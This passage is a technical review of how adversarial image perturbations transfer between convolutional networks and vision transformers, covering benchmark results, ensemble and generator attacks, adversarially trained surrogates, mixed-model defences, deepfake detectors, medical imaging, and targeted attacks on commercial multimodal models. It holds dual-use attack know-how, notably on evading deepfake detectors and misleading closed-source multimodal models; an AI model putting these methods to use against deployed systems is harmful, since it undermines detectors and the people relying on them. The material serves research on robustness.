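- The average number of the 18 models that an example fools, including its own surrogate.
- The share of examples that fool all 18.

On the last measure, the best attack from ResNet-50 scored 1.2% and the best from ViT-B/16 scored 5.6%. The strongest attack tested from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 13.4% of the time. These results cover the attacks available in 2023.

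### Images that the target already misclassifies

The benchmark includes images that a target misclassified before the attack, but does not report how many. The scores of the weakest attacks give a rough idea of the number, because an attack that almost never works should score little more than the clean error rate.

Against the adversarially trained network, every gradient-based attack scored between 39.7% and 49.7%, and the lowest score of any untargeted attack was 38.4%. If 38.4% is the clean error rate, c, and perturbations never correct an error, an attack with a measured success rate of p fools a share (p − c)/(1 − c) of the images the target had classified correctly. By this formula, MI-FGSM's rate falls from 40.6% to 3.6%, OPS's from 60.9% to 37% and DRA's from 70.8% to 53%. Scores against randomised smoothing have a similar floor at about 26%.

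Clean errors have a smaller effect on the rates for ViT, but they matter for weak attacks. BIM has the lowest success rate from ResNet-50 to ViT, 7.5%, so ViT's clean error rate should be no higher than that. If it were 7.5%, excluding clean errors would lower MI-FGSM's rate from 14.5% to 7.6%, close to the 6.2% that Yu and colleagues measured on filtered images, but would lower OPS's 90.6% by less than a point. The limits are looser for the CNN targets. BIM's rates were 36.5% on VGG-16 and 33.6% on MobileNet-v2, and clean errors could make up a large part of them. Clean errors could therefore inflate the average rates from ViT to CNNs more than those from CNNs to transformers.

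Targeted attacks largely avoid the problem because they succeed only if the target model predicts one particular wrong label, which rarely happens by chance. Wang and colleagues ran these attacks for 300 steps. From ResNet-50, the best targeted rate on ViT was 41.5%, achieved by Learn to Transform (L2T), which searches for good combinations of input changes. BSR fell from 54.3% to 4.4%. Against the adversarially trained network, almost every targeted attack scored 0.3% or less. OPS was an odd exception, scoring 45.2% there but only 13.0% on ViT. The defence columns for OPS may count any wrong label, which would put the 45.2% close to the floor seen in the untargeted tests.

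### The average column and the cost of an attack

Wang and colleagues rank attacks by their average success rate over all 13 targets, including the surrogate. MI-FGSM averages 38.3%, but 33.1% without its near-perfect score on the surrogate, ResNet-50. OPS loses less than a point when the surrogate is excluded, so the full average understates its lead. In the ensemble tests, four of the 13 targets are surrogates, and excluding them lowers the basic ensemble attack's average from 66.8% to 52.2%.

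The choice can also change how the attacks rank. A few attacks, including Self-Ensemble with Token Refinement, use surrogates that their designers trained, and these attacks score well below 100% in the column for the standard ViT. With that column included, Self-Ensemble with Token Refinement averages 54.6%, behind the 56.4% of SAPR, an attack that shuffles tokens before each attention layer. Without it, Self-Ensemble with Token Refinement leads by 53.6% to 52.8%.

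The rankings also don't account for computation, although the attacks differ widely in how much they need. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report it, and they warn against comparing attacks from different categories, since an attacker can often combine them. A benchmark that matched computation would give each attack the same number of gradients, so attacks that normally need fewer could use more steps or more copies.

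Two attacks can rank differently in different studies. In the 2026 benchmark, variance tuning fooled ViT more than twice as often as MI-FGSM (31.9% against 14.5%). In the 2023 tests, it did slightly worse than MI-FGSM when transferring in either direction between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The studies used different step sizes and numbers of steps, which may explain the reversal, but neither tested this.

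The surrogate's weights and the file format can also change the results of the same attack. The widely used torchvision library now provides ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes the models more robust, so "ResNet-50" can refer to different weights in different papers. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights. Some studies test adversarial examples as unrounded numbers, but a real attacker would usually have to submit an image file, in which every pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding turns a change of 6.4 into a change of 6. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each example as a PNG or JPG before testing it. JPG compression also discards fine detail, which may remove part of the perturbation.

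## Several surrogates, surrogates trained differently, and mixed defences

In the 2026 benchmark, attacking four CNNs together fooled a ViT less often than the better attacks on a single CNN did. An attacker who wants to fool both families can add a ViT to the ensemble or choose a surrogate trained differently. Defenders can also mix the families by keeping both a CNN and a ViT and not revealing which will classify an image.

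### Averaging the gradients of a CNN and a ViT

When an attacker averages the gradients of several surrogates, the parts on which the surrogates agree add up, while a quirk of one surrogate shrinks. An ensemble of CNNs still leaves the quirks that CNNs share. Adding a ViT should reduce those as well, but the two families often disagree about the direction in which to change a pixel. Here is an invented example with four pixel values:

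| Pixel value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN gradient | 4 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| ViT gradient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

Under the linear approximation, an FGSM step on the CNN alone raises the CNN's loss by 9ε and lowers the ViT's by ε. A step along the signs of the average gradient raises both, by 7ε and 3ε. The largest possible increases are 9ε for the CNN and 5ε for the ViT, but no step achieves both, because the two gradients have opposite signs for values 2 and 4. For each of these values, the average takes the sign of the larger gradient. If the ViT's gradients were ten times smaller, the average would have the same signs as the CNN's gradient, and the ViT would have no effect on the step.

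Cao and colleagues observed this kind of imbalance when they weighted four transformer surrogates equally. The attack fooled Visformer-S, which had the largest loss, almost every time, but it fooled ViT-B/16 and a version of DeiT-B less than 80% of the time, although it had full access to both.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* attributes the conflict between CNNs and ViTs to their reliance on different image regions. When the researchers replaced the regions most important to ResNet-18 with noise, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell by up to 30%, while the accuracy of two small ViTs fell by less than 10%. This shows that the two families use different regions, but it does not measure how much their gradients disagree.

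### The mix of surrogates

The same paper introduces an ensemble attack called NAMEA, which repeats three steps ten times:

1. From the current image, it takes 16 small steps, each along the gradient of one surrogate, and keeps the last gradient, g₁.
2. It returns to the current image and takes 16 more steps. Before each one, it covers the regions most important to the chosen surrogate with noise, so that the gradient has to come from the rest of the image. It keeps the last gradient, g₂.
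3. It sets g₂ to zero in the regions that the last surrogate relies on, adds g₁, and takes one ordinary step along the sum.

The experiments varied the mix of surrogates while holding their number at three. These are NAMEA's average success rates without momentum, at ε = 8, on nine transformers and eight CNNs:

| Surrogates | Transformers | CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three CNNs | 13.4 | 41.8 |
| Two CNNs and a ViT | 28.4 | 43.3 |
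| One CNN and two ViTs | 37.9 | 41.8 |
| Three ViTs | 41.1 | 26.6 |

Replacing one CNN with a ViT doubled success on transformers without reducing it on CNNs. Replacing the last CNN raised success on transformers by only 3 points and lowered it on CNNs by 15. Using one model from each family therefore provides most of the benefit, although the specific models also changed from row to row. The earlier asymmetry also appears here, with three ViTs fooling CNNs twice as often as three CNNs fooled transformers.

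The main comparison used ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and two small ViTs as surrogates, again at ε = 8, and every attack used momentum and DI. SMER, the strongest competing attack, attacks the surrogates one at a time and adjusts the weight given to each by reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Transformers | CNNs | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 50.0 | 63.5 | 0.03 |
| SMER | 72.1 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
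| NAMEA | 77.5 | 83.7 | 0.91 |

NAMEA takes 30 times as long as plain averaging, so its 20 to 28 point lead over averaging comes partly from extra computation. It leads SMER by about 5 points, and their running times are more similar. Dropping g₂ lowered success by 9.2 points. To check whether the extra copies of the image explained the gain from g₂, the researchers replaced the noise-covered copies with copies altered by BSR. This version did worse, which supports the idea that the regions a surrogate neglects hold useful information. At the usual budget of 16, NAMEA averaged 96.2% success over all 17 targets, compared with 78.7% for plain averaging.

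### Altering each member of the ensemble

ViT-EnsembleAttack, from Cao and colleagues, uses ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a version of DeiT-B as surrogates, with no CNN. It makes three altered versions of each surrogate. One randomly drops attention heads, one randomly rescales attention scores, and one mixes the output of each MLP with a shuffled copy of itself. The attack then targets all the altered versions together.

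FPR's designers chose how strongly to alter a model by tuning on the targets. Cao and colleagues tuned on the surrogates instead, which a real attacker could also do. For each surrogate, they tried up to 50 settings on 4,000 images that were not in the final test, and kept the setting whose adversarial examples best fooled the other three surrogates.

The attack has two further components. One gives surrogate i, with loss Lᵢ, a weight proportional to (L_max/Lᵢ)², where L_max is the largest loss in the ensemble. If two surrogates have losses of 4 and 2, their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The other triples the step size, from 1.6 to 4.8. The table gives average success rates at ε = 16:

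| Components | Transformers | CNNs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain averaging) | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Reweighting | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| Larger steps | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Altered models | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| Altered models and reweighting | 95.7 | 81.0 |
| Altered models and larger steps | 98.0 | 88.1 |
| All three | 98.4 | 88.3 |

Altering the models helped most, especially against CNNs. Reweighting added almost nothing once the steps were larger, so the surrogates that plain averaging neglected may mostly have needed larger steps. Larger steps alone gained about 17 points on both model families, and the competing attacks did not use them. SMER averaged 71% on the CNNs, 17 points behind the full attack but only about 10 behind the version with ordinary steps.

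Two columns in the results look unreliable. One transformer target, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, misclassified 97% to 98% of the images under every attack, including attacks that fooled the other transformers only about half the time. Something other than the attacks probably caused these errors, which raise the transformer averages. The column for MobileViTv2, a hybrid of convolution and attention, matches the average of the seven CNN columns in every row, so it probably contains no measurements of that model.

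The remaining gap of 10 points between transformers and CNNs is small for an ensemble without a CNN, although Visformer-S does contain convolutions.

### A generator trained on both families

Some attacks train a neural network, called a generator, to produce adversarial examples, so that the attacker does not have to optimise each image from scratch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, trained one on examples made on VGG-16 and ViT-B. Their attack, JAD, uses a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image and then decodes the result. During training, a heatmap A guides the generator towards regions that matter to both models:

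A = w_C · A_C + w_V · A_V

Here A_C and A_V are the heatmaps of the CNN and the ViT, and the weights depend on each map's average strength. A weighted average does not pick out the regions that both families rely on, although Li and colleagues say that A does. With equal weights, a region that scores 0.9 for the CNN and 0.1 for the ViT gets the same value as one that scores 0.5 for both. Multiplying the maps would favour the shared region.

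JAD achieved its highest success rates, 95% to 100% on six ImageNet models, when it could query the target up to 1,000 times per image, so these are not transfer results. In a separate comparison with transfer attacks, with VGG-16 listed as the surrogate, JAD averaged 81.1% on transformers, while the best competitor reached 63.9%. Both reached about 93% on CNNs.

This comparison is weak evidence for three reasons. The generator learned from both a ViT and VGG-16, while the competitors apparently used only the listed surrogate. The published algorithm limits how much the compressed image changes, not how much the pixels change, so the decoded image may exceed the budget of 16. All six of JAD's figures in the ResNet-50 row are multiples of 1/38, as they would be if the test had used only 38 images, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points.

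### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also improve transfer with a single surrogate by choosing one with different training. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, showed this with targeted attacks. Their surrogates were ResNet-50s adversarially trained against perturbations of limited ℓ₂ length. A limit of 0.1, on a scale of 0 to 1, is tiny. Spread evenly over an image, it changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. The attack itself used ε = 16, 300 steps and a combination of momentum, DI and TI. These are some of the success rates:

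| Limit in the surrogate's training | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

CLIP here is a ViT that learned to match images with captions. The CNN targets were easiest to fool with a surrogate trained at 0.1, while the ViT and CLIP were easier to fool with one trained at 1. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use the non-robust features that ordinary models use, so attacks on it do not alter those features. If so, the higher optimum for the two transformers suggests that they depend less on such features than CNNs do, which fits the frequency theory.

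Awad and colleagues tested the effect for untargeted attacks in December 2025. They adversarially trained 36 models against perturbations of up to 2 grey levels, then compared four small surrogates with their ordinary counterparts. The table gives the average accuracy of the targets on the resulting examples, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogate and target | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | Robust surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, robust target | Robust surrogate, robust target |
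| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN to CNN | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| CNN to ViT | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT to CNN | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

Robust surrogates did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was transfer from ViT-Tiny to an ordinary ViT-B/16, where the ordinary surrogate was closely related to the target. Averaged over both kinds of target, the robust surrogate did better in all four family pairings.

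Between families, using robust surrogates instead of ordinary ones strengthened attacks on ordinary targets by 18 points from CNN to ViT and by 7 points from ViT to CNN. Attacks from ordinary surrogates had lowered the CNNs' accuracy slightly more than the ViT's, but attacks from robust surrogates lowered the ViT's accuracy by 49 points and the CNNs' by 43. Adversarial training seems to remove more of what is specific to CNNs than of what is specific to ViTs, though the comparison used only one ViT surrogate and one ViT target.

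Awad and colleagues use heatmaps to illustrate their shared-features explanation. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on its feathers and the background.

### Self-supervised surrogates

In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used two ViT-B/16 surrogates trained without labels, DINO (by contrastive learning) and MAE (by masked image modelling). For their attack, dSVA, they trained a generator for one pass over ImageNet to make the adversarial image's features in each model as different as possible from the clean image's. The attack targets the keys in DINO and the queries in MAE, both in the second-to-last layer.

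They tested it at ε = 10. The table shows averages of their results over six CNNs and five transformers. CDA is an older generator attack, trained here on an ordinary supervised ViT-B/16, and ATT uses the same model.

| Attack | CNNs | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATT | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| CDA | 84.7 | 63.6 |
| dSVA, DINO only | 78.8 | 45.9 |
| dSVA, MAE only | 83.4 | 48.1 |
| dSVA, both | 91.7 | 63.6 |

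Combining DINO and MAE added 8 points on CNNs and 16 on transformers over the better single model. The two share an architecture, so an ensemble can also benefit from differences in training alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to DINO capturing overall shape and MAE capturing local texture.

The case for self-supervision itself is less clear. Wu and colleagues report that their method did better with either self-supervised model than with a supervised ViT. But CDA, using a supervised ViT, matched the full dSVA on transformers and beat it on Swin-B and PiT-B. dSVA was ahead only on CNNs, by 7 points.

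PNA discards the gradient through the queries and keys because it transfers badly, but dSVA attacks the queries and keys directly and transfers well. PNA's success therefore does not show that attacks should always avoid attention. The difference in transfer may come from the objectives, since PNA tries to change the label the surrogate predicts, while dSVA only tries to disturb the surrogate's features.

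### Choosing between a ViT and a CNN at random

Low transfer between the families can also serve as a defence. Mahmood and colleagues proposed a classifier in 2021 that holds a ViT and a BiT model and picks one at random for each image. If an attack fools the ViT with probability p_V and the CNN with probability p_C, it fools this classifier with probability

½ · p_V + ½ · p_C

On ImageNet, a direct attack fooled the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 every time, and examples made on it fooled BiT-152x4 26.3% of the time. If the defence uses each model with equal probability, an attacker who knows only the ViT therefore succeeds ½ · 100% + ½ · 26.3%, or about 63% of the time. An attack on the BiT model alone would succeed about 57% of the time.

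That is better than 100%, but the protection depends on the attacker having only one try. If the classifier chooses between the two models again each time it receives an image, the 26.3% of examples that fool both models always work, and the others work half the time. After three submissions of each image, the attacker has succeeded with 91% of them.

An attacker who knows both models does not need to rely on transfer. Mahmood and colleagues built the Self-Attention blended Gradient Attack (SAGA) for this case. At each step it moves the image along

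sign( α_C · ∇J_C + α_V · φ ⊙ ∇J_V )

where J_C and J_V are the two models' losses, α_C and α_V are weights, and φ is a map of the ViT's self-attention that emphasises the regions it attends to. SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. So the gradients of a ViT and a CNN conflict, but not enough to prevent one perturbation from fooling both.

The defence did much better against attackers without access to either model. Mahmood and colleagues tried an attack that transfers examples from a surrogate and one that queries the target repeatedly. They report that a ViT paired with a BiT model was unprecedentedly robust to these attacks, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Random choice probably also makes queries less informative, because the classifier can give different answers for the same image.

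### Random choice against newer transfer attacks

The mixed-ensemble attacks of 2025 look for perturbations that fool both transformer and convolutional surrogates, so they are in effect SAGA without access to the target. The success rates of these perturbations on two individual models are enough to calculate how often they would fool a classifier that picks between the two.

NAMEA's targets included ViT-B and BiT-50x1, a model that Mahmood and colleagues also used. At ε = 8, with momentum and DI, NAMEA fooled them 72.7% and 86.0% of the time, so it would fool a random choice between them 79% of the time. In the 2021 measurements, the figure for the same kind of pair is only 40%, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and twice the budget. Plain averaging of NAMEA's four surrogates would reach 53% at ε = 8. Images that the models misclassify even without an attack may raise the figure for BiT-50x1.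 The weakest attack in the NAMEA paper fooled ViT-B only 3.9% of the time, so such images hardly affect its figure.

These figures suggest that the random choice would offer little protection against an attacker with good public surrogates. A pair of larger models might do better, since BiT-152x4, which NAMEA's tests did not include, was harder to fool than BiT-50x1 in the 2021 measurements. A classifier trained on private data might also do better. The ensemble attacks above used surrogates trained on the same classes as their targets, but one attacker in the 2021 study had to train a surrogate on a tenth of the data and did badly without pretraining.

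Adversarially training both models in a mixed defence would help only against some attackers. In the results from Awad and colleagues, the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and EfficientNetV2-L classify 67% of clean images correctly on average. At ε = 16, choosing between them at random would give 49% accuracy on adversarial examples made on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0, but only 12% on those made on an adversarially trained one.

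## Trials on other tasks and on systems in use

Nearly all the results so far come from models that classify ImageNet photographs. Models in other applications have different training data, and attackers often know less about them. The best-controlled evidence comes from deepfake detection, where researchers have separated the effect of model family from that of training.

### Deepfake detectors

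A deepfake detector labels an image real or fake, and an attack succeeds when the detector labels a fake as real. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compared 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (the underlying image models), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of fakes to train on. Three of the backbones were CNNs (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three were transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).

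The researchers attacked 2,000 fake images at ε = 8 with AutoAttack and with CW-EOT, which averages gradients over slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the image. To measure the effect of a shared property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the gain in success rate, in percentage points.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
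| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Model family, with different backbones | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The last row shows how much an attacker gains by attacking, for example, a CNN with examples made on another CNN instead of on a transformer. The gain is statistically significant under both attacks. It is small in percentage points but not small relative to the average success rate over all pairs, which was only 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. Under CW-EOT, sharing pretraining helped three times as much as sharing an architecture family. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

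These averages describe an attacker who picks one surrogate blindly. The researchers also counted an image as vulnerable if any example made on a permitted surrogate fooled the target. The share of vulnerable images was 64.5% even when they excluded surrogates with the target's backbone or its full training set. That still leaves 30 or 40 surrogates and two attacks, or 60 to 80 tries per image, and the attacker needs feedback from the target to know which one worked. The rule also permits surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, which mattered most under CW-EOT.

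Transfer from CNNs to transformers looks much worse in *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026). With three CNN detectors as surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled each of them at least 98.9% of the time on 713 compressed fakes, but fooled a ViT-B/16 detector 6.8% of the time and a Swin-B detector 5.4%. DI beat MI-FGSM in the ImageNet tests but did worse here (3.8% on ViT-B/16), while TI reached 15.1%. The weakest attacks in the study scored under 1%, so the targets rarely missed unaltered fakes, and such errors cannot have inflated these rates much.

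The paper's own attack, which uses language models to choose and mix five attack methods, reached 44.3% and 40.8%. It needs about 13,400 passes through the surrogates per image, compared with 300 for MI-FGSM, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from better choices. On 693 higher-quality fakes, it reached 32.1% and 28.7%.

Korgialas and colleagues did not test MI-FGSM on an unseen CNN, so its low rates could reflect poor transfer between any two detectors. *MIG-COW* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) did include an unseen CNN. It used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 detectors as surrogates, with a budget of about five grey levels, to attack a ViT-B/16 detector and a variant of DenseNet-121. The attack fooled the ViT 3.5% of the time. It fooled the DenseNet variant more often, but still only 10.8% of the time, even though that detector is closely related to one of the surrogates.

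Seo and colleagues then added a publicly available ViT-B/16 detector to the surrogates. Although it shared the target's architecture, success on the target fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, or from about 49 to about 21 of the 1,403 images. The added detector recognised only about 70% of the fakes, while the target was almost perfect. Seo and colleagues conclude that functional similarity, meaning that two models respond to images in similar ways, matters more than a shared architecture. The result is consistent with that view, but the new surrogate differed from the target in both training data and accuracy, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

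The study of 60 detectors found that a shared backbone improves transfer on average. The detectors that shared a backbone always differed in pretraining or training data, since otherwise they would be the same model. So a shared architecture can help even when training differs, but it does not guarantee transfer from a badly matched surrogate.

### Medical images

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested four CNNs and three transformers on four sets of medical images: tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They used seven attacks and five budgets, for a total of 3,500 combinations of data set, budget, surrogate, target and attack. Attacks transferred between different transformers 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, and between different CNNs 72.0% to 82.4% of the time. They conclude that an attacker with one ViT can reliably fool other ViTs.

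These figures are hard to accept as measures of transfer because they barely changed with the perturbation budget. As ε rose from 2 to 32, the CNN rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%, and the transformer rate between 91.4% and 92.8%. The choice of attack also made little difference, as six of the seven attacks, from FGSM to variance tuning, scored between 80.5% and 81.4% against unseen models, although they differ widely on ImageNet.

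Errors on clean images would explain both patterns, because Curl and colleagues count them as successful attacks. They also used models with ImageNet weights, without fine-tuning them on medical images. A model that guesses among five, seven or nine classes is wrong 80%, 86% or 89% of the time, which is close to the reported rates. The remaining attack, an ensemble, succeeded 92.3% of the time, but it combined the gradients of all the models in a family, apparently including the target.

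Curl and colleagues instead take the flat curves as evidence that attack success is largely unrelated to perturbation size. To test that, they would have to repeat the experiment on fine-tuned models and count only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. They measured transfer only within each family, so even corrected figures would not show how well attacks transfer between CNNs and ViTs.

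### Patches and edited images

An adversarial patch replaces part of an image completely, with no limit on how much each pixel changes, and an attacker could print one on clothing to hide from a camera. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a patch method designed for CNN person detectors. The method adds fabric-like folds while optimising the patch. They tested it on four ViT-B/16 models that they had fine-tuned to decide whether an image shows a person.

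| Model | Pretraining | Success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, with labels | 40.04 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 65.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, with labels | 66.40 |
| DINO | Self-supervised | 99.97 |

Cools and colleagues describe this as transfer from CNNs to ViTs, but they list a separate number of optimisation steps for each ViT, so they seem to have optimised the patches directly on the ViTs. That would show transfer of the method rather than of the patches. They applied all the patches digitally and did not print any.

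They also did not compare the patches with random noise. A patch started at about a third of the image's area, and they resized it to between 30% and 60% of the image for testing. Random noise of that size might also hide many people, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from the optimisation.

The success rate also counts people the model missed even on clean images, which have no patch. The paper gives two conflicting clean results for DINOv3. The model found 68.58% of the people in one test, but the paper also lists an accuracy of 94.2%, apparently on images of people. Excluding the clean misses would lower the 65.17% success rate against DINOv3 to about 49% or 63%, respectively. The differences between the other models are too large for clean errors to explain, but with only one model per type of pretraining, they cannot establish that a larger training set or a particular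 method made a model more robust.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) presents an attack that changes the whole scene in an image. A language model proposes a new background, different weather or another surface material, and an image generator makes the edit. The attack searches for edits that make a classifier fail, using up to 100 queries and no gradients from the classifier.

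Song and colleagues then tested the edited images on other models, including state-space models, which read the patches in sequence and update an internal state, usually without attention. These are the average success rates, in percent, without the model that the attack queried:

| Model queried | CNNs | Transformers | State-space models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 58 | 51 | 46 |
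| Swin-B (transformer) | 54 | 51 | 45 |
| Vision Mamba (state-space model) | 50 | 46 | 31 |

The CNNs were easiest to fool in every row, so a target's robustness seems to matter more than whether it belongs to the same family as the queried model. Errors on clean inputs probably contribute little to the scores, because the weakest attack in the comparison scored at most 12.4% on any target and under 4% on most transformers and state-space models.

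DiffAttack, which does use gradients, gave results closer to those of Hwang and colleagues, who had placed small versions of Swin and ConvNeXt in the same cluster. Images made on Swin-B fooled ConvNeXt 67.2% of the time, and those made on ConvNeXt fooled Swin-B 88.2% of the time, in each case the highest rate among unseen models.

The edited images may be hard for reasons other than adversarial weaknesses, since fog or an unusual material can make an object difficult for any model to recognise. A language model, not people, judged whether the edits looked natural and kept the object intact. Song and colleagues reused their edit instructions on 21,500 new images. The 11 classifiers misclassified an average of 43% of these images with instructions found on Swin-B, and 31% with instructions from a version of the attack without its guided search. Both figures include images that the classifiers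 misclassified even before editing.

### Commercial multimodal models

A multimodal large language model answers questions about a picture using vectors produced by an image encoder. Companies keep their commercial encoders secret, so attackers use open encoders as surrogates, most often versions of CLIP. The attacks are usually targeted, which means they alter one picture, within ε = 16, until the surrogates represent it much like a second picture. An attack succeeds if the commercial model describes the altered picture much as it describes the second one. Another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold.

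In May 2026, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, reported results with three CLIP ViTs as surrogates and with a single ViT-B/16:

| Commercial model | Three surrogates (%) | One surrogate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8 | 14 |

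Using several surrogates matters far more here than in the benchmark of ImageNet attacks. Letting the commercial models reason before answering changed the rates by less than three points, which suggests that the errors arise in the image encoder.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the idea that the surrogate-specific part of a gradient is mostly in its high frequencies. The evidence was again mixed. Damping those frequencies raised attack success by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it by 2.3 on Gemini 3 Flash.

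More recent attacks do better. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, averaged a 75.0% success rate on six commercial models. They chose the attack's settings by measuring success on the same six models, so this figure may be slightly too high. In August 2026 they tried five newer models and averaged 66.7%. The rate was 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The success rate of the strongest competing attack also fell, from 58.9% to 45.2%, so the newer models were probably harder to fool.

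Some of the methods developed on CNN classifiers still help. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues, with 100 image pairs per model, their attack's success rate averaged 67.5% without input changes and 81.8% with Admix. With their own method, which varies brightness and colour balance, it reached 85.5%. JPEG compression lowered that only to 80.3%, and the most effective defence, which reconstructs the image with a neural network, lowered it to 58.7%.

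### Attention-based attacks and the family distinction

Neither of these comparisons on commercial models includes PNA, PatchOut or any of their successors. Yuan and colleagues mention TESSER and COGO but exclude them as methods for classification and detection. Liu and colleagues tested their computation-redundancy attack on multimodal models, but only open ones. PNA would be easy to add because the surrogates are ViTs, but it might help less than it does on ImageNet. The attacks on multimodal models match features instead of changing a label, and Wu and colleagues' feature attack transferred well while targeting the queries and keys directly.

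Companies do not disclose whether their commercial models use a CNN or a transformer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) lists the surrogates behind five leading attacks. Three of the attacks use only CLIP encoders, and the other two add DINOv2 and InternVL3, a small open multimodal model. All of these surrogates are transformers, so the experiments cannot show whether adding a CNN would help.

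Transfer can fall sharply even between transformers. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on multimodal agents, reports 82% success on CLIP ViT-L/14 but 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper calls this test preliminary and rounds its figures. The attack probably used CLIP as a surrogate. If so, part of the drop is the difference between attacking a known model and an unknown one.

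For multimodal models, then, how the encoder was trained may now hinder transfer more than whether it is a transformer or a CNN, as pretraining did for the deepfake detectors under CW-EOT. Architecture still matters where CNNs remain in use, as in deepfake detection. It could also matter for multimodal models if a CNN surrogate exposed weaknesses that a set of transformers misses. Researchers could test this by replacing one of the CLIP ViTs with a CNN trained in the same way.
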